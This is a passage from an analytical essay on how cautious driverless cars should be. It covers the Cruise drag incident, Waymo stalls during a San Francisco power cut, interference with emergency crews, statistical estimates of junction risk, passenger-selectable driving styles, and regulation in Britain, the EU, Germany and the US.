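Exponent calculated that the car would have missed her if it had begun to brake the moment she landed, but that would have left no time to recognise her. It also concluded that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted when the Nissan hit her. That is hard to accept given the recorded speeds. When the Nissan hit her, the car was about 23 metres from the point of impact, and it needed less than 13 metres to stop, assuming a one-second reaction and the braking value that Graubohm and colleagues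 used. The explanation may be in Exponent's working, much of which Cruise blacked out in the public copy. Exponent thought a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Cruise told NHTSA in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) that the car had "braked aggressively", but it slowed by only half a mile per hour before it touched her.

The second movement is much harder to defend. The software chose its response to a collision based on what the car had hit, where the impact was, and how severe it seemed. It treated anything that wasn't a vehicle as a person, so it was already responding as if the car had hit somebody. After a frontal impact, it would have kept the car where it was. But the woman was so close that the lidar sensors could detect only her raised leg, and the software recorded a side impact, after which it was programmed to pull over into the outermost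 lane. The car was already in that lane, but an error in its map kept the software from detecting this. One of the car's cameras had her legs in view the whole time. The car finally stopped because her body was making a wheel slip, and Koopman says it might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet.

Pulling over is often right, since a car stopped in a traffic lane holds people up and may be hit from behind. Engineers call the car's intended stable stop a "minimal risk condition". Koopman objects to the name because the definition doesn't guarantee that the risk is minimal. He argues that after a collision, a car should not move until it is clear where every pedestrian is, including anyone who might be underneath.

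The official American values used earlier support him. If the car stands still for a minute and delays 20 people, the lost time is worth about $4.40. A serious injury is valued at $987,000, so waiting is worthwhile if the chance that someone is under the car is above roughly one in 220,000. The chance is far higher than that after the car hits something its software already presumes to be a person. The wait need not have been long. Remote assistants connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already moving. One of them later described seeing the woman flung onto the bonnet and hearing the bumps.

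Thubron reports in *NHTSA opens investigation into Waymo after robotaxi hits child near school* that after the collision in Santa Monica, the Waymo car also moved to the side of the road and stayed there until the police released it. The girl had already stood up and walked to the pavement, so moving the car did not endanger her.

Koopman suspects that the Cruise car acted so quickly partly because of criticism. In the months before the collision, San Francisco had complained repeatedly about Cruise cars that stopped and blocked the street.

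### When in doubt, stop

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car sometimes also sent a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo had introduced these checks "out of an abundance of caution" when its fleet was small. Its cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but they sent so many requests at once that the assistants fell behind, and the cars waited in the road.

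*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account. By Waymo's count, 829 of its cars were in the affected area between noon and 11 pm, and they stalled for more than two minutes 1,593 times. In about 96% of these cases, the stoppage ended when the car drove on. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counts at least 63 cars that someone had to retrieve by hand.

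A stalled Waymo car held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Another blocked a fire engine on its way to a burning building, and the dispatcher who called Waymo's emergency line was still on hold ten minutes later. At the substation, firefighters had to move a Waymo car to make room for more crews. City dispatchers called the emergency line 31 times in about five hours, and one call lasted 53 minutes. SFMTA concedes that it can't easily separate the harm done by the cars from the harm done by the power cut, and that its staff were too busy to record every case.

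A precaution that is sensible for one car can stop much of a fleet, as a simple model with invented numbers shows. Suppose 800 cars are on the road and the remote assistants can answer 40 requests a minute. If each car asks for help once an hour, about 13 requests arrive each minute and nobody waits long. If each car instead asks after every ten minutes of driving, 800 moving cars would send 80 requests a minute, twice as many as the assistants can answer. The queue grows until only 400 cars are still moving, because 400 moving cars send 40 requests a minute. The other 400 are stopped in the road, each waiting about ten minutes for an answer. Waymo's real ratio of assistants to cars is not public, and according to SFCTA, the company declined to disclose it at a city hearing in March 2026.

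Koopman told Fortune (2025) that developers generally program driverless cars to stop when they are unsure. Stopping is still a moral decision, because it moves the risk from people near the car to people further away, whom its sensors will never detect. If a 40-minute delay raised the ambulance patient's chance of dying by one percentage point, the harm was worth $94,000 at the official value of a life, the same as delaying about 7,000 passengers by an hour. The engineers who added the confirmation check were probably thinking about a collision at the junction, not the patient.

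The head of George Mason University's robotics centre said in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) that the outage was "not an edge case", since California often loses power.

#### Ambulances, fire engines and police lines

On 1 March 2026, a gunman in Austin killed three people and injured 15. According to The Austin Chronicle, an ambulance commander told a city hearing that a Waymo car stopped in the middle of a street about eight minutes after the first emergency call and blocked an ambulance, which had to take another route. The car was picking up a passenger nearby, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026). Route Fifty's *Questions about self-driving cars amplify after one blocked an ambulance* (2026) reports that the incident didn't significantly hinder the response.

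By July, NHTSA had identified a "pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews and was demanding a solution, according to *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders* (Moon, 2026). Waymo responds to such criticism by saying that these incidents make up a tiny fraction of its millions of rides, according to *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026). That may well be true, but the share of all rides is a poor measure of how the cars behave in emergencies. A regulator would want to know how often a driverless car gets in the way when it meets an ambulance, and how that compares with human drivers.

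Driverless cars also make the opposite mistake, driving on when they should slow down or stop. On a freeway near San Francisco, police cars were slowing traffic so officers could clear debris from the road. A Waymo car tried to get past them until an officer steered into its path, according to an NBC Bay Area report cited in Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*. Another Waymo had earlier driven through a Los Angeles street where police were holding a suspect at gunpoint.

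San Diego city councillor Marni von Wilpert said of emergency crews that "nothing should be in their way" (KPBS, *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis*, 2026). If that were a fixed rule, a car with a woman underneath it would have to drive away when a fire engine came up behind it. The opposite rule, to stay still whenever in doubt, kept the ambulance waiting in San Francisco.

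After a collision, waiting a few seconds lets a human assistant check the video to find out whether someone is under the car. But at a dark signal, the assistant probably learns little that the car's sensors haven't already detected, and the queue behind the car grows. Where the car waits also matters, because waiting at the kerb or before entering a junction leaves room for an ambulance.

Someone at the scene also needs to be able to overrule the car. According to SFMTA, firefighters now try hand signals, then talk to the company through the car's speaker. If the company can't move the car remotely, it may release the controls to the firefighters. These steps take time away from fighting the fire.

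Waymo responded to the power cut by giving its cars information about outages so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". That is reasonable if the cars judge those junctions well. But if Koopman is right, complaints about stationary cars had already contributed to a Cruise car moving too soon.

### A death as evidence of danger

If a driver killed a pedestrian at a junction last month and the wreckage is gone, should a driverless car slow down there more than it would elsewhere?

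A recent death at a junction might be a reason to slow down there, either because it suggests that the junction is dangerous or because people owe the dead some respect. One reason can apply without the other. If the city has since rebuilt the junction, the death is poor evidence about the new layout, but the family's grief is the same. There is nobody to mourn when a pedestrian narrowly escapes, but the junction may be just as dangerous.

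If junctions of a certain type average 0.02 deaths a year, or one every 50 years, a junction with one death in the past five years has an observed rate of 0.2 a year, ten times the average. That rate almost certainly overstates the junction's danger, because a single death can happen by bad luck at a fairly safe junction.

A better estimate combines the junction's own record with what is known about similar junctions. Let the true rates vary according to a gamma distribution, a standard curve for quantities that can't be negative, with shape k and mean m. If deaths occur at random at each junction's own rate, the best estimate after d deaths in t years is

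(k + d)/(k/m + t).

A shape of k = 1 means that junctions vary widely, with about one in seven at least twice as dangerous as the average. If the average is m = 0.02 deaths a year, the estimate for a junction with one death in five years is (1 + 1)/(50 + 5), or about 0.036 deaths a year. For a junction with no deaths in those five years, it is 1/55, or about 0.018, half as high.

How much a death raises the estimate depends on how much junctions differ in risk. If they were nearly alike (a shape parameter of 10), the estimate would rise only to 0.022. If a few were very dangerous and most were safe (a shape parameter of 0.2), it would rise to 0.08.

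Doubling the estimate can change what the car should do. Suppose 10,000 vehicles a day pass each junction. At the junction where someone died, the chance of a death per passing vehicle is about one in 100 million, and avoiding that risk is worth about 9.4 cents at the official value of preventing a death. Slowing down takes two seconds of one passenger's time, worth about three-quarters of a cent, so it is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by at least 8%. At the junction with no death, it has to cut the risk by about 16%. A slowdown that cuts the risk by 10% is therefore justified only at the first junction. This calculation leaves out injuries and the effect on traffic behind.

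The circumstances of a death may matter more than the number of deaths. A death caused by a drunk driver running a red light is weak evidence about the risk from a driverless car. But if a hedge hid the victim from the driver, it could also hide other pedestrians from a driverless car's sensors.

#### Regression to the mean

Places chosen for an unusually bad record tend to do better afterwards even if nobody changes anything, because part of the bad record was bad luck. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. For a junction with one death in the last five years, this effect alone would reduce the expected number in the next five to about 0.18.

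If a carmaker slowed its fleet at every junction where someone had recently been killed, deaths there could fall by four-fifths over five years even if the slowing made no difference. To measure the effect, the carmaker would have to compare those junctions with others that had equally bad records but where its cars had not slowed. Road engineers routinely adjust crash records to account for declines that would have happened anyway.

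#### Places with no recorded deaths

Under the same assumptions, 10,000 junctions would have about 1,000 deaths in five years, and about 9,090 of the junctions would have none. In the following five years, roughly 830 of the next 1,000 deaths would happen at those 9,090 junctions, because there are so many of them. A policy of slowing only at junctions where someone has died would therefore not apply at the sites of more than four-fifths of the later deaths.

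Having driverless cars slow down only where someone has been killed would be unfair to people who live beside a junction with constant near misses, because they would have to wait for a death before the cars slowed there. A dangerous place might also lack a crash record because the police file poor reports, or because residents are so afraid of the road that they no longer cross it.

Near misses would be a better guide than deaths because there are many more of them. If a typical junction had 20 sudden stops for pedestrians a year, five years would give about 100 events, enough to tell a bad junction from an unlucky one. Uber's safety drivers had this kind of information before Elaine Herzberg died. Driverless fleets could collect it automatically and share it with cities. But a fleet would record few near misses in neighbourhoods where it has few customers, because it rarely drives there.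 Engineers should therefore count near misses per mile driven and treat places with little data as uncertain rather than safe.

A wide, poorly lit road with a bus stop opposite a school is dangerous even before anyone is hurt there. A driverless car can slow down wherever it detects those features, so it doesn't need a record of injuries to recognize the danger.

### Respect for the dead

People lower their voices at a graveside and often slow down for a funeral procession. Driving fast past the flowers at a junction where a child died last week can seem callous even if it endangers nobody.

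It is less clear that a car can show respect. A driver who slows at the flowers is acknowledging the death, but the software would only be following a setting. The setting could still express the respect of the people who chose it, as a flag at half-mast does. But a flag works because people know what it means. If the car slowed from 30 mph to 25 without explanation, its passengers would probably assume it was slowing for traffic, and the family would never know about the gesture.

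A general rule of this kind would also be hard to apply. Somebody has probably died on most old city streets, so the company would have to decide how long after a death the rule applies and whether murders count. It would also have to decide what to do about deaths that weren't reported in the news, because a rule based on news coverage would leave those victims out.

Respect is a better reason to slow down when mourners are present. They may also be distracted and step off the kerb, so slowing down is safer too. If a family asks for slower traffic during a vigil, the city can set a temporary speed limit for every vehicle. A company whose car killed someone has a further reason to keep its fleet away from the spot for a while, and a detour is little trouble. None of this justifies a permanent slowdown at a junction that is no more dangerous than others.

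### Caution across a whole fleet

After a publicised death, a company may make all its cars more cautious, as Uber did after the death in Tempe. It can be rational to do this after a single event, because the whole fleet usually shares any fault found in one driverless car, whereas we can infer little about other human drivers from one person's mistake.

By 3:45 the next morning, a Cruise engineer had posted on an internal channel that the car had moved with the woman underneath. According to Quinn Emanuel, more than 100 employees knew this before the company briefed regulators that day, but nobody at Cruise pointed it out to NHTSA or to California's motor vehicle department. Cruise says it played or tried to play the full video, and that poor internet connections may have kept officials from seeing it properly. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

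Until then the fleet kept running. Koopman reports that Cruise's chief executive justified this by calling the collision an "extremely rare event" and pointing to the company's overall safety record. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) later estimated that the fault could contribute to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If each of the 950 affected cars drove 50,000 miles a year, that would mean between one such collision every two years and nearly five a year.

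Although the event was rare, Cruise could easily have told every car to stay where it was after any collision until a person had checked the video. Koopman recommends going further and taking a fleet out of service after a major event. A pause makes sense while nobody knows the cause, because the company can't yet tell how many other situations the fault affects. As the cause becomes clear, the company can limit the precaution to those situations.

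Cruise eventually paused all its driving in the United States, including cars with human drivers. The collision fault can't explain why it paused the human-driven cars, since a person at the wheel would not have pulled forward. Cruise said it wanted time to examine its processes and improve how it operated, which may have been a good reason after what its staff had failed to tell regulators. The full pause would have been an overreaction to the fault alone.

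Publicity itself is not evidence of danger. A company can test its response to a crash by asking whether it would make the same change if the same data had come from a near miss that got no press coverage. If not, it is probably reacting to the headlines, or else it has been neglecting its near misses. Extra caution can also harm people, as the power cut showed, so the company should decide at the start what evidence would lead it to relax the new setting.

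Regression to the mean applies to fleets as well as junctions. If a company slows its cars after its worst month, the next month will probably be better whether or not slowing down helped. The company could test whether it helps by applying the new setting to a random half of the fleet and comparing near misses between the two halves, since deaths are too rare to show a difference.

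## Who sets the level of caution: passengers, makers and regulators

After the collisions in Tempe and San Francisco, Uber and Cruise decided for themselves how much more cautious their cars should become. Passengers could instead make part of that decision by choosing a setting, or a public authority could make it for every car on the road.

### Driving styles that owners can choose

Tesla has gone further than most carmakers in giving owners a choice. In October 2020 it began releasing Full Self-Driving Beta to selected owners. This test software could roll through a four-way stop at up to 5.6 mph. It did this only if the owner had enabled the feature, every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less, and the car had a clear view with no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Despite the software's name, a human driver had to supervise it, so these were not driverless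 cars.

With the reaction time and braking that Graubohm and colleagues assumed, a car at 5.6 mph can stop within 3 metres. Rolling through a stop sign is illegal, but under Tesla's conditions it may well have been less dangerous than passing a parked van at 20 mph, which is legal. After two meetings with NHTSA in January 2022, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars and disabled the rolling-stop feature, although it knew of no crash the feature had caused. The recall was based on the traffic rule and a general statement that failing to stop could make a crash more likely, with no estimate of the added risk.

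Tesla still lets drivers choose a driving style. In October 2025 it added one called "Mad Max", which drives faster and changes lanes more often than the existing "Hurry". "Sloth" is at the other end of the range. NHTSA said that it was gathering information from Tesla and that the person behind the wheel remained fully responsible for driving.

NHTSA's answer works only while somebody is driving. An owner who selects Mad Max can still brake, and the police can fine her if the car speeds. A passenger in a driverless car could not correct a bad decision after choosing the setting, and might not be held responsible for it either. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 includes immunity for drivers, according to Mondaq's *Robotaxis, ADAS And The Regulatory Framework For Self-driving Vehicles In Great Britain*.

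### The tunnel and the ethical knob

Philosophers and lawyers first debated personal settings for crash dilemmas. In a 2014 article for the website Robohub, Jason Millar, a Canadian philosopher and engineer, imagined a driverless car approaching a narrow mountain tunnel. A child runs across the road and trips in front of the entrance. The car can either kill the child or swerve into the tunnel wall and kill its passenger.

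Millar argued that the maker should not decide what the car does. Doctors may not impose a treatment on a competent patient, even if they are sure it is best for her, because the decision concerns her own life and depends on her values. In Millar's view, an engineer who settles in advance whether the passenger will die makes the same kind of decision for the passenger. In a small online poll about the case, 44% of respondents wanted the passenger to decide, 33% preferred lawmakers and 12% preferred the maker.

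Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, proposed a dial that would let a passenger set how much her own life counts against other people's, from altruist through impartial to egoist. Part of their reasoning is that the law often excuses a person who harms someone else to save her own life, but a programmer who makes the same choice months earlier is in no danger and can't rely on that excuse.

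Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller (2017) replied in *Autonomous Cars* that personal settings would leave everyone worse off. Their argument uses the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by being selfish, whatever the others do, but everyone does worse if all are selfish than if none are. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a selfish setting lowers its owner's yearly risk of death by one in a million but raises other people's risk by three in a million in total. Each owner has a reason to choose it, but if everyone does, each person's own setting lowers their risk by one in a million while other people's settings raise it by three in a million.

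People may also choose the selfish setting because they don't want others to exploit them, even if they would accept an impartial one if others did the same. Gogoll and Müller conclude that the state should require a single setting that minimises total harm. They think people would have reason to welcome this because it would lower their own risk.

### A passenger in a hurry

In everyday driving, a passenger who chooses a bolder setting mostly gains time, and people outside the car bear most of the risk. This weakens Millar's comparison with medicine, because pedestrians never agreed to the passenger's setting in the way that a patient consents to a risk to herself.

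Whether Gogoll and Müller's argument applies here depends on who the passengers and pedestrians are. A hypothetical hurried setting saves one minute per ride, worth about 22 cents by the official American values used earlier. It adds a one-in-500-million chance of death for the passenger, which costs her about 2 cents. It also adds a larger risk for people outside the car, and the table compares two sizes of that risk.

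In the first town, every resident takes one ride a day and all share the outside risk equally. In the second, half the residents take two rides a day, and the other half only walk and bear all the outside risk. The figures show each person's gain or loss if every passenger chooses the hurried setting.

| Added risk of a death outside the car, per ride | First town: everyone | Second town: riders | Second town: walkers |
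|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 million | loses 27 cents a day | gain 41 cents a day | lose 94 cents a day |
| 1 in 100 million | gains 11 cents a day | gain 41 cents a day | lose 19 cents a day |

In the first town, Gogoll and Müller's argument holds for the larger risk. Each passenger gains 20 cents by hurrying on her own ride, but everyone is worse off when all of them hurry. With the smaller risk, a compulsory cautious setting would make everyone worse off. The argument therefore supports a common level of caution, but not necessarily the most cautious one available.

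The argument fails in the second town. Riders there gain from hurrying at either level of risk, so a compulsory setting would not serve their interests. The reason to restrict them is that it is unfair to save a minute by endangering people who get nothing in return. That reason seems at least as good as Gogoll and Müller's, but it won't persuade a rider who cares only about herself.

Most passengers also walk, so a real city lies somewhere between the two towns. Small children are closer to the walkers in the second town, because they cross the road every day but don't order taxis.

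An insurer could charge the hurried passenger for the risk she creates. If the charge were 47 cents a ride, the cost of the larger risk, a passenger who valued the minute saved at 22 cents would choose not to hurry. The charge would reduce hurrying but wouldn't make it fair, because a rich enough passenger would still pay and the pedestrian would be compensated only if the car hit her.

Passengers can reasonably control things that mainly affect themselves, such as how sharply the car pulls away on an empty road or whether it takes a longer route to avoid freeways. But a slow setting can also delay people behind the car, so someone other than the passenger has to limit the settings at both ends.

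### What makers decide in private

In today's driverless taxis, most of these decisions are the maker's. Its engineers choose how fast the software should assume a hidden child might walk, how likely a collision must be before the car brakes hard, and how low the software's confidence must fall before it contacts a remote assistant. Companies publish crash rates for whole fleets but seldom publish these settings. Waymo's answers to NHTSA about school zones, for instance, are blank in the public copy.

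A company has understandable reasons to keep its settings secret. Competitors could copy them, and a lawyer for an injured child could show a jury the exact walking speed the company designed the car for, even if the company had chosen that speed responsibly. But secrecy also prevents parents from objecting to that speed before anyone is hurt.

A bolder setting shortens rides, lets each car carry more passengers in a day and reduces complaints about cars that block the street. Waymo says it provides over half a million trips a week (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide*, 2026). If a bolder setting saved 30 seconds on each trip, passengers would save about 4,200 hours a week, worth $2.9 million a year at the official American value of time. Ignoring injuries, the setting would be worthwhile only if it caused less than about one extra death every three years.

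The maker would not gain all of that $2.9 million, because passengers keep most of the benefit of arriving sooner. A single death could cost it far more than $9.4 million if it lost its permits, as Cruise did. It therefore has a strong reason to avoid deaths that make headlines, but much less reason to count harm that nobody traces back to it, such as an old man who stops using a crossing or a patient whose ambulance arrives late.

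Caution has commercial costs too. A very cautious car is slow, irritates passengers and takes up more of the remote assistants' time. If one company makes its cars gentler around pedestrians, passengers may switch to a faster competitor, though pedestrians would prefer both companies to slow their cars. Gogoll and Müller's argument applies quite well to these companies, since each might be willing to slow its cars if the others had to do the same.

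Two of Waymo's recalls in 2026 concerned how cautious its cars were. In April, an empty car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove in. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) describes the defect, which affected 3,791 vehicles, as slowing for standing water on faster roads without stopping. Slowing down is a poor compromise between stopping and carrying on if the water is too deep to cross at any speed.

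In June the company recalled 3,871 vehicles because they could drive into closed construction zones on freeways. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026) counts at least 13 incidents, six in Phoenix and seven in the San Francisco area. The recall filing, quoted by Freedom Bunker, attributes the fault partly to "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". As with the school buses, the car followed one sensible aim at the expense of another. Stopping in a live freeway lane is dangerous, but so is driving at speed among road workers. Outsiders learned how the software ranked these dangers only after it had failed.

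### The careful human driver as a legal standard

Regulators in Europe have mostly tried to set the level of caution by comparing the car with a good human driver. Britain's Act requires the government's safety principles to aim for cars that are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for British roads that are safer than they would be without the cars.

The government published its draft in June in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026). The Act allowed the government to set a higher standard than that of a careful and competent driver, but it chose an equivalent one. It argued that nobody had defined a measurable higher standard, and that going beyond the international rules would delay cars that could save lives. It added that a careful and competent driver is better than the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk or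 distracted.

People have long disagreed about the phrase "competent and careful." The Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, offered three possible standards: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer than the average driver. Respondents agreed only that the cars should be safer than human drivers in general. In a later consultation, 56% supported "competent and careful" and 39% opposed it. Members of the public in government workshops moderately supported the phrase but often found it ambiguous.

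The draft describes behaviour so that it can be tested. Its ten principles require a car to anticipate hazards, obey traffic law, adapt to road conditions and behave predictably, among other things. The government's vehicle and driving-test agencies are adapting the framework that examiners use for human learners.

An examiner applying this to the parked van would probably fail a car that drove past a line of school traffic at 30 mph. But she might pass both a car that went by at 20 mph and one that slowed to 12, since careful drivers do both. She is also unlikely to detect risk differences as small as those in the earlier calculations, where one death in 207 million passes was enough to justify slowing down. Tests of human learners have the same limitation, but a learner who passes drives only one car, while driverless software that passes could drive many.

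The draft limits the maker in two useful ways. One principle forbids a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users, so a company could not offset extra danger to pedestrians with fewer injuries to passengers. Under another, data from human drivers should represent drivers in Great Britain who are unimpaired and undistracted and who obey traffic rules. A company that trained its software on recordings of drivers would have to leave out those who speed past crossings, but it could still include those who pass parked vans at a speed that is legal but too fast.

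In *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport*, Lucie Clinch and Julian Chamberlayne of the law firm Stewarts say they think the draft is too weak in places. They object that being "considerate around" vulnerable people sounds less demanding than careful and competent driving. They also want cars to take active steps to minimise risk, not just "seek to" minimise it. These changes would make it easier to criticise a careless maker, but they would not specify how fast engineers should make a car drive.

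The principles are not yet in force. The government still has to analyse the responses, and Parliament must approve the final text, according to techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*. techUK, a trade association, supports the draft's use of behaviours instead of numerical targets but wants more guidance on how to apply them. The government has also laid regulations for a separate permit scheme for driverless passenger services, announced in the Department for Transport's *Automated passenger services permitting scheme* (2026).

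The European Union uses much the same comparison. Its 2022 regulation, which Graubohm and colleagues criticised for not defining how cars should behave near hidden pedestrians, requires cars to be free of "unreasonable" risk. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* that the regulation defines unreasonable risk as more risk than a competently and carefully driven car would pose, but never defines risk itself. The regulation also requires cars to protect human life first and to adapt to the flow of traffic, which Nolte and colleagues think leaves developers some room to trade safety against mobility.

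On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted a regulation that extends the comparison with human drivers to much of the world. The United States, China, the EU, Japan and Britain supported it. Automated driving must match or exceed that of a competent human driver, according to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Makers must also provide evidence that their system poses no unreasonable risk, submit to audits and monitor their cars in service. AFP's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* quotes a UN official who expects the regulation to take effect in January 2027.

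The countries adopted identical rules under two treaties. Under the first, a car approved in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the second, which has no such arrangement. The regulation standardises how a maker must argue that its cars are safe enough, and an authority can reject a bad argument. But the maker still chooses how the car drives past the van, and drafts the argument that this choice is safe enough.

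### Numbers in the law

A legislature could instead set a numerical safety target. The British government considered requiring driverless cars to have a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but decided against it, partly because early fleets will be too small to show whether they meet the target.

A rough calculation supports this for deaths. Great Britain has about five road deaths per billion vehicle miles, or one every 200 million. A fleet would need to drive about 600 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower. That would take a hundred cars 120 years if each drove 50,000 miles a year. Minor collisions are much more frequent, so their rate could be measured sooner, but a fleet that has few of them can still pose too great a risk to children.

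A footnote in the EU regulation suggests that one death per 10 million hours of operation could be an acceptable rate for introducing automated driving in comparable services. At an average of 20 mph, that is one death every 200 million miles, the same as Britain's current rate. Makers may use other measures if they can justify them.

Even a binding limit on deaths would apply only to the fleet's total. A company could meet it with cars that drive very safely on quiet roads but take more risks outside schools. It could also meet it with cars so slow that nobody would want to ride in them. The maker would still decide who bears the risk and how much travel time to give up to reduce it further.

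German law comes closer to regulating individual decisions. At junctions, a driverless car must keep its time to collision, the time before it would hit another vehicle if both stayed on their current courses, above three seconds. If the other vehicle is approaching at 30 mph, it covers about 40 metres in that time. An engineer can program this rule and an inspector can check it. But a maker may depart from it after a systematic safety evaluation. Nolte and colleagues note that the law refers to the wrong technical standard for that evaluation, one that covers electrical faults and not driving behaviour.

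Other parts of the same German regulation are too strict to follow literally. Authorities must revoke a permit if a danger to life "cannot be ruled out", but that danger can never be ruled out for a moving car. The regulation also contains two conflicting comparisons with human drivers. One passage accepts the risk typical of local traffic, while another requires test cases that can show the automated car is safer than human-driven ones. Nolte and colleagues worry that such wording leaves developers unable to tell which trade-offs the law permits until a court decides.

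Germany's 2017 ethics rules, written by a commission the transport ministry appointed, have a similar tension. They justify licensing automated cars only if the cars cause less harm than human drivers. Once that condition is met, they accept the risk that technology can't remove. But they also call for defensive driving that poses "as little risk as possible" to vulnerable road users. A car that followed this literally would pass every van at Graubohm and colleagues' extreme speeds, so someone has to decide how much remaining risk is reasonable.

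Under one of the commission's rules, people who create the risks of mobility must not sacrifice people who are not involved. The commission was writing about unavoidable crashes, but the same principle counts against letting a passenger in a hurry put a stranger at risk to save a minute. Germany later wrote the priority of human life into its road traffic law. The commission's other rules still have influence, but they bind carmakers only if a statute adopts them.

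### Gerdes's answer: the duties drivers already have

Chris Gerdes, an emeritus professor of mechanical engineering at Stanford, thinks the answer regulators and engineers are looking for already exists. He and colleagues at Ford examined traffic codes, appeal court decisions and the instructions judges give juries. In Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), he describes this body of law as a social contract among drivers, built up over more than a century.

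Under this contract, every driver owes other road users a duty of care. A driverless car should meet that duty by obeying traffic law, except when it has to break the law to avoid a collision. For example, it may cross a double yellow line to avoid a cyclist who falls in front of it if the opposite lane is empty, but it may not speed just because everyone else does.

Gerdes also uses the duty to answer the trolley problem. If another driver runs a red light, the car must do everything physically possible to avoid hitting him, but it may not swerve into someone who has done nothing wrong. The car does not add up the likely injuries on each side. Gerdes doubts that software could make such a calculation reliably and thinks a company that killed one person to save five would face heavy liability.

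One advantage of the proposal is that courts and legislatures developed these duties in public, and a company can't quietly change them. The duties also settle the case of the hurried passenger, because she can't waive a duty that the car owes to someone else.

Gerdes says the duties come down to a few simple rules, such as keeping a safe following distance and driving at a reasonable and prudent speed. But they leave out the figures an engineer most needs, such as how fast it is reasonable to drive past a parked van. Courts usually decide such questions after a collision, for one driver on one street. They rarely hear about the thousands of drivers who passed the same van at the same speed without hitting anyone.

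American negligence law has a well-known formula for reasonable care, which Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947 in a case about a barge. A person is negligent if she omits a precaution whose burden B is less than the probability P of the harm times the size L of the loss:

B < P·L.

For the three vans on the narrow street, applying Hand's formula again means comparing a short delay with a small chance of a death, which requires the same missing data on how often people step out. Courts do not always use the formula, and juries more often hear about a "reasonable person". Somebody still has to weigh the delay against the risk under that standard, but without the arithmetic.

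Small children are a problem for Gerdes's claim that a car that meets its duties will collide only when someone else breaches theirs, or when something like a mechanical failure or a falling tree intervenes. A four-year-old who walks out from behind a van has breached no duty, because the law does not expect her to judge traffic as an adult would. The claim then holds only if a car that hits her was going too fast. That may be right, but it assumes an answer to how fast the car should go, which the duty was supposed to settle.

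It is also unclear whether duties written for people are strict enough for machines. A reasonable driver takes a second or more to react and can't look in every direction at once. If the car can do better, a jury might expect it to brake sooner than a person could, or might excuse it under the human standard. Gerdes responds to the first possibility by saying that the car should use its full abilities once a collision threatens. He says much less about how those abilities should affect its speed beforehand.

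His exception for breaking traffic law may also be too narrow. A car behind a cyclist who has stopped to mend a chain can avoid a collision by waiting, so on a strict reading it could never cross the double line to pass her. The principle is still a better default than letting a company decide which laws its cars may break, and a legislature could add exceptions where waiting makes no sense.

### Recalls, permits and California's freeways

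The United States relies less on advance approval. Makers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, which do not specify when a driverless car must slow down or yield. If a defect poses an unreasonable risk to safety, the maker must recall the vehicles, and NHTSA can order a recall.

Recalls correct both too little caution and too much. Tesla had to remove its rolling stops and Waymo had to change how its cars respond to school buses, while Zoox recalled cars that braked too suddenly. But each recall covers one fault, so a maker that learns its cars were not cautious enough at floods or stop signs still has to guess whether the agency would accept how fast they pass parked vans.

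States can also attach conditions to a company's permit. In April 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted rules that let it restrict part of a company's driverless service without suspending all of it. The rules also let police cite a company for its cars' traffic violations. Emergency officials can require cars to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*.

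On 11 November that year, the DMV used its new power to bar Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, quotes the department's finding of "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo had returned to freeways in July with new software after the construction-zone recall. On 5 November three of its cars drove into an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars on Interstate 280, as described earlier.

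Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions, and suspended freeway rides in its other cities too. It also claims an overall record of 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

As with the school buses, a good average does not resolve a complaint about a repeated fault. The DMV had evidence that an earlier repair had not worked, and only cones separated the road workers at risk from traffic. Waymo's own reports strengthen the case for the order. According to TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*, they list eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. These dates show that the company kept its cars on freeways for several days after the Burlingame incident, and that the fault recurred.

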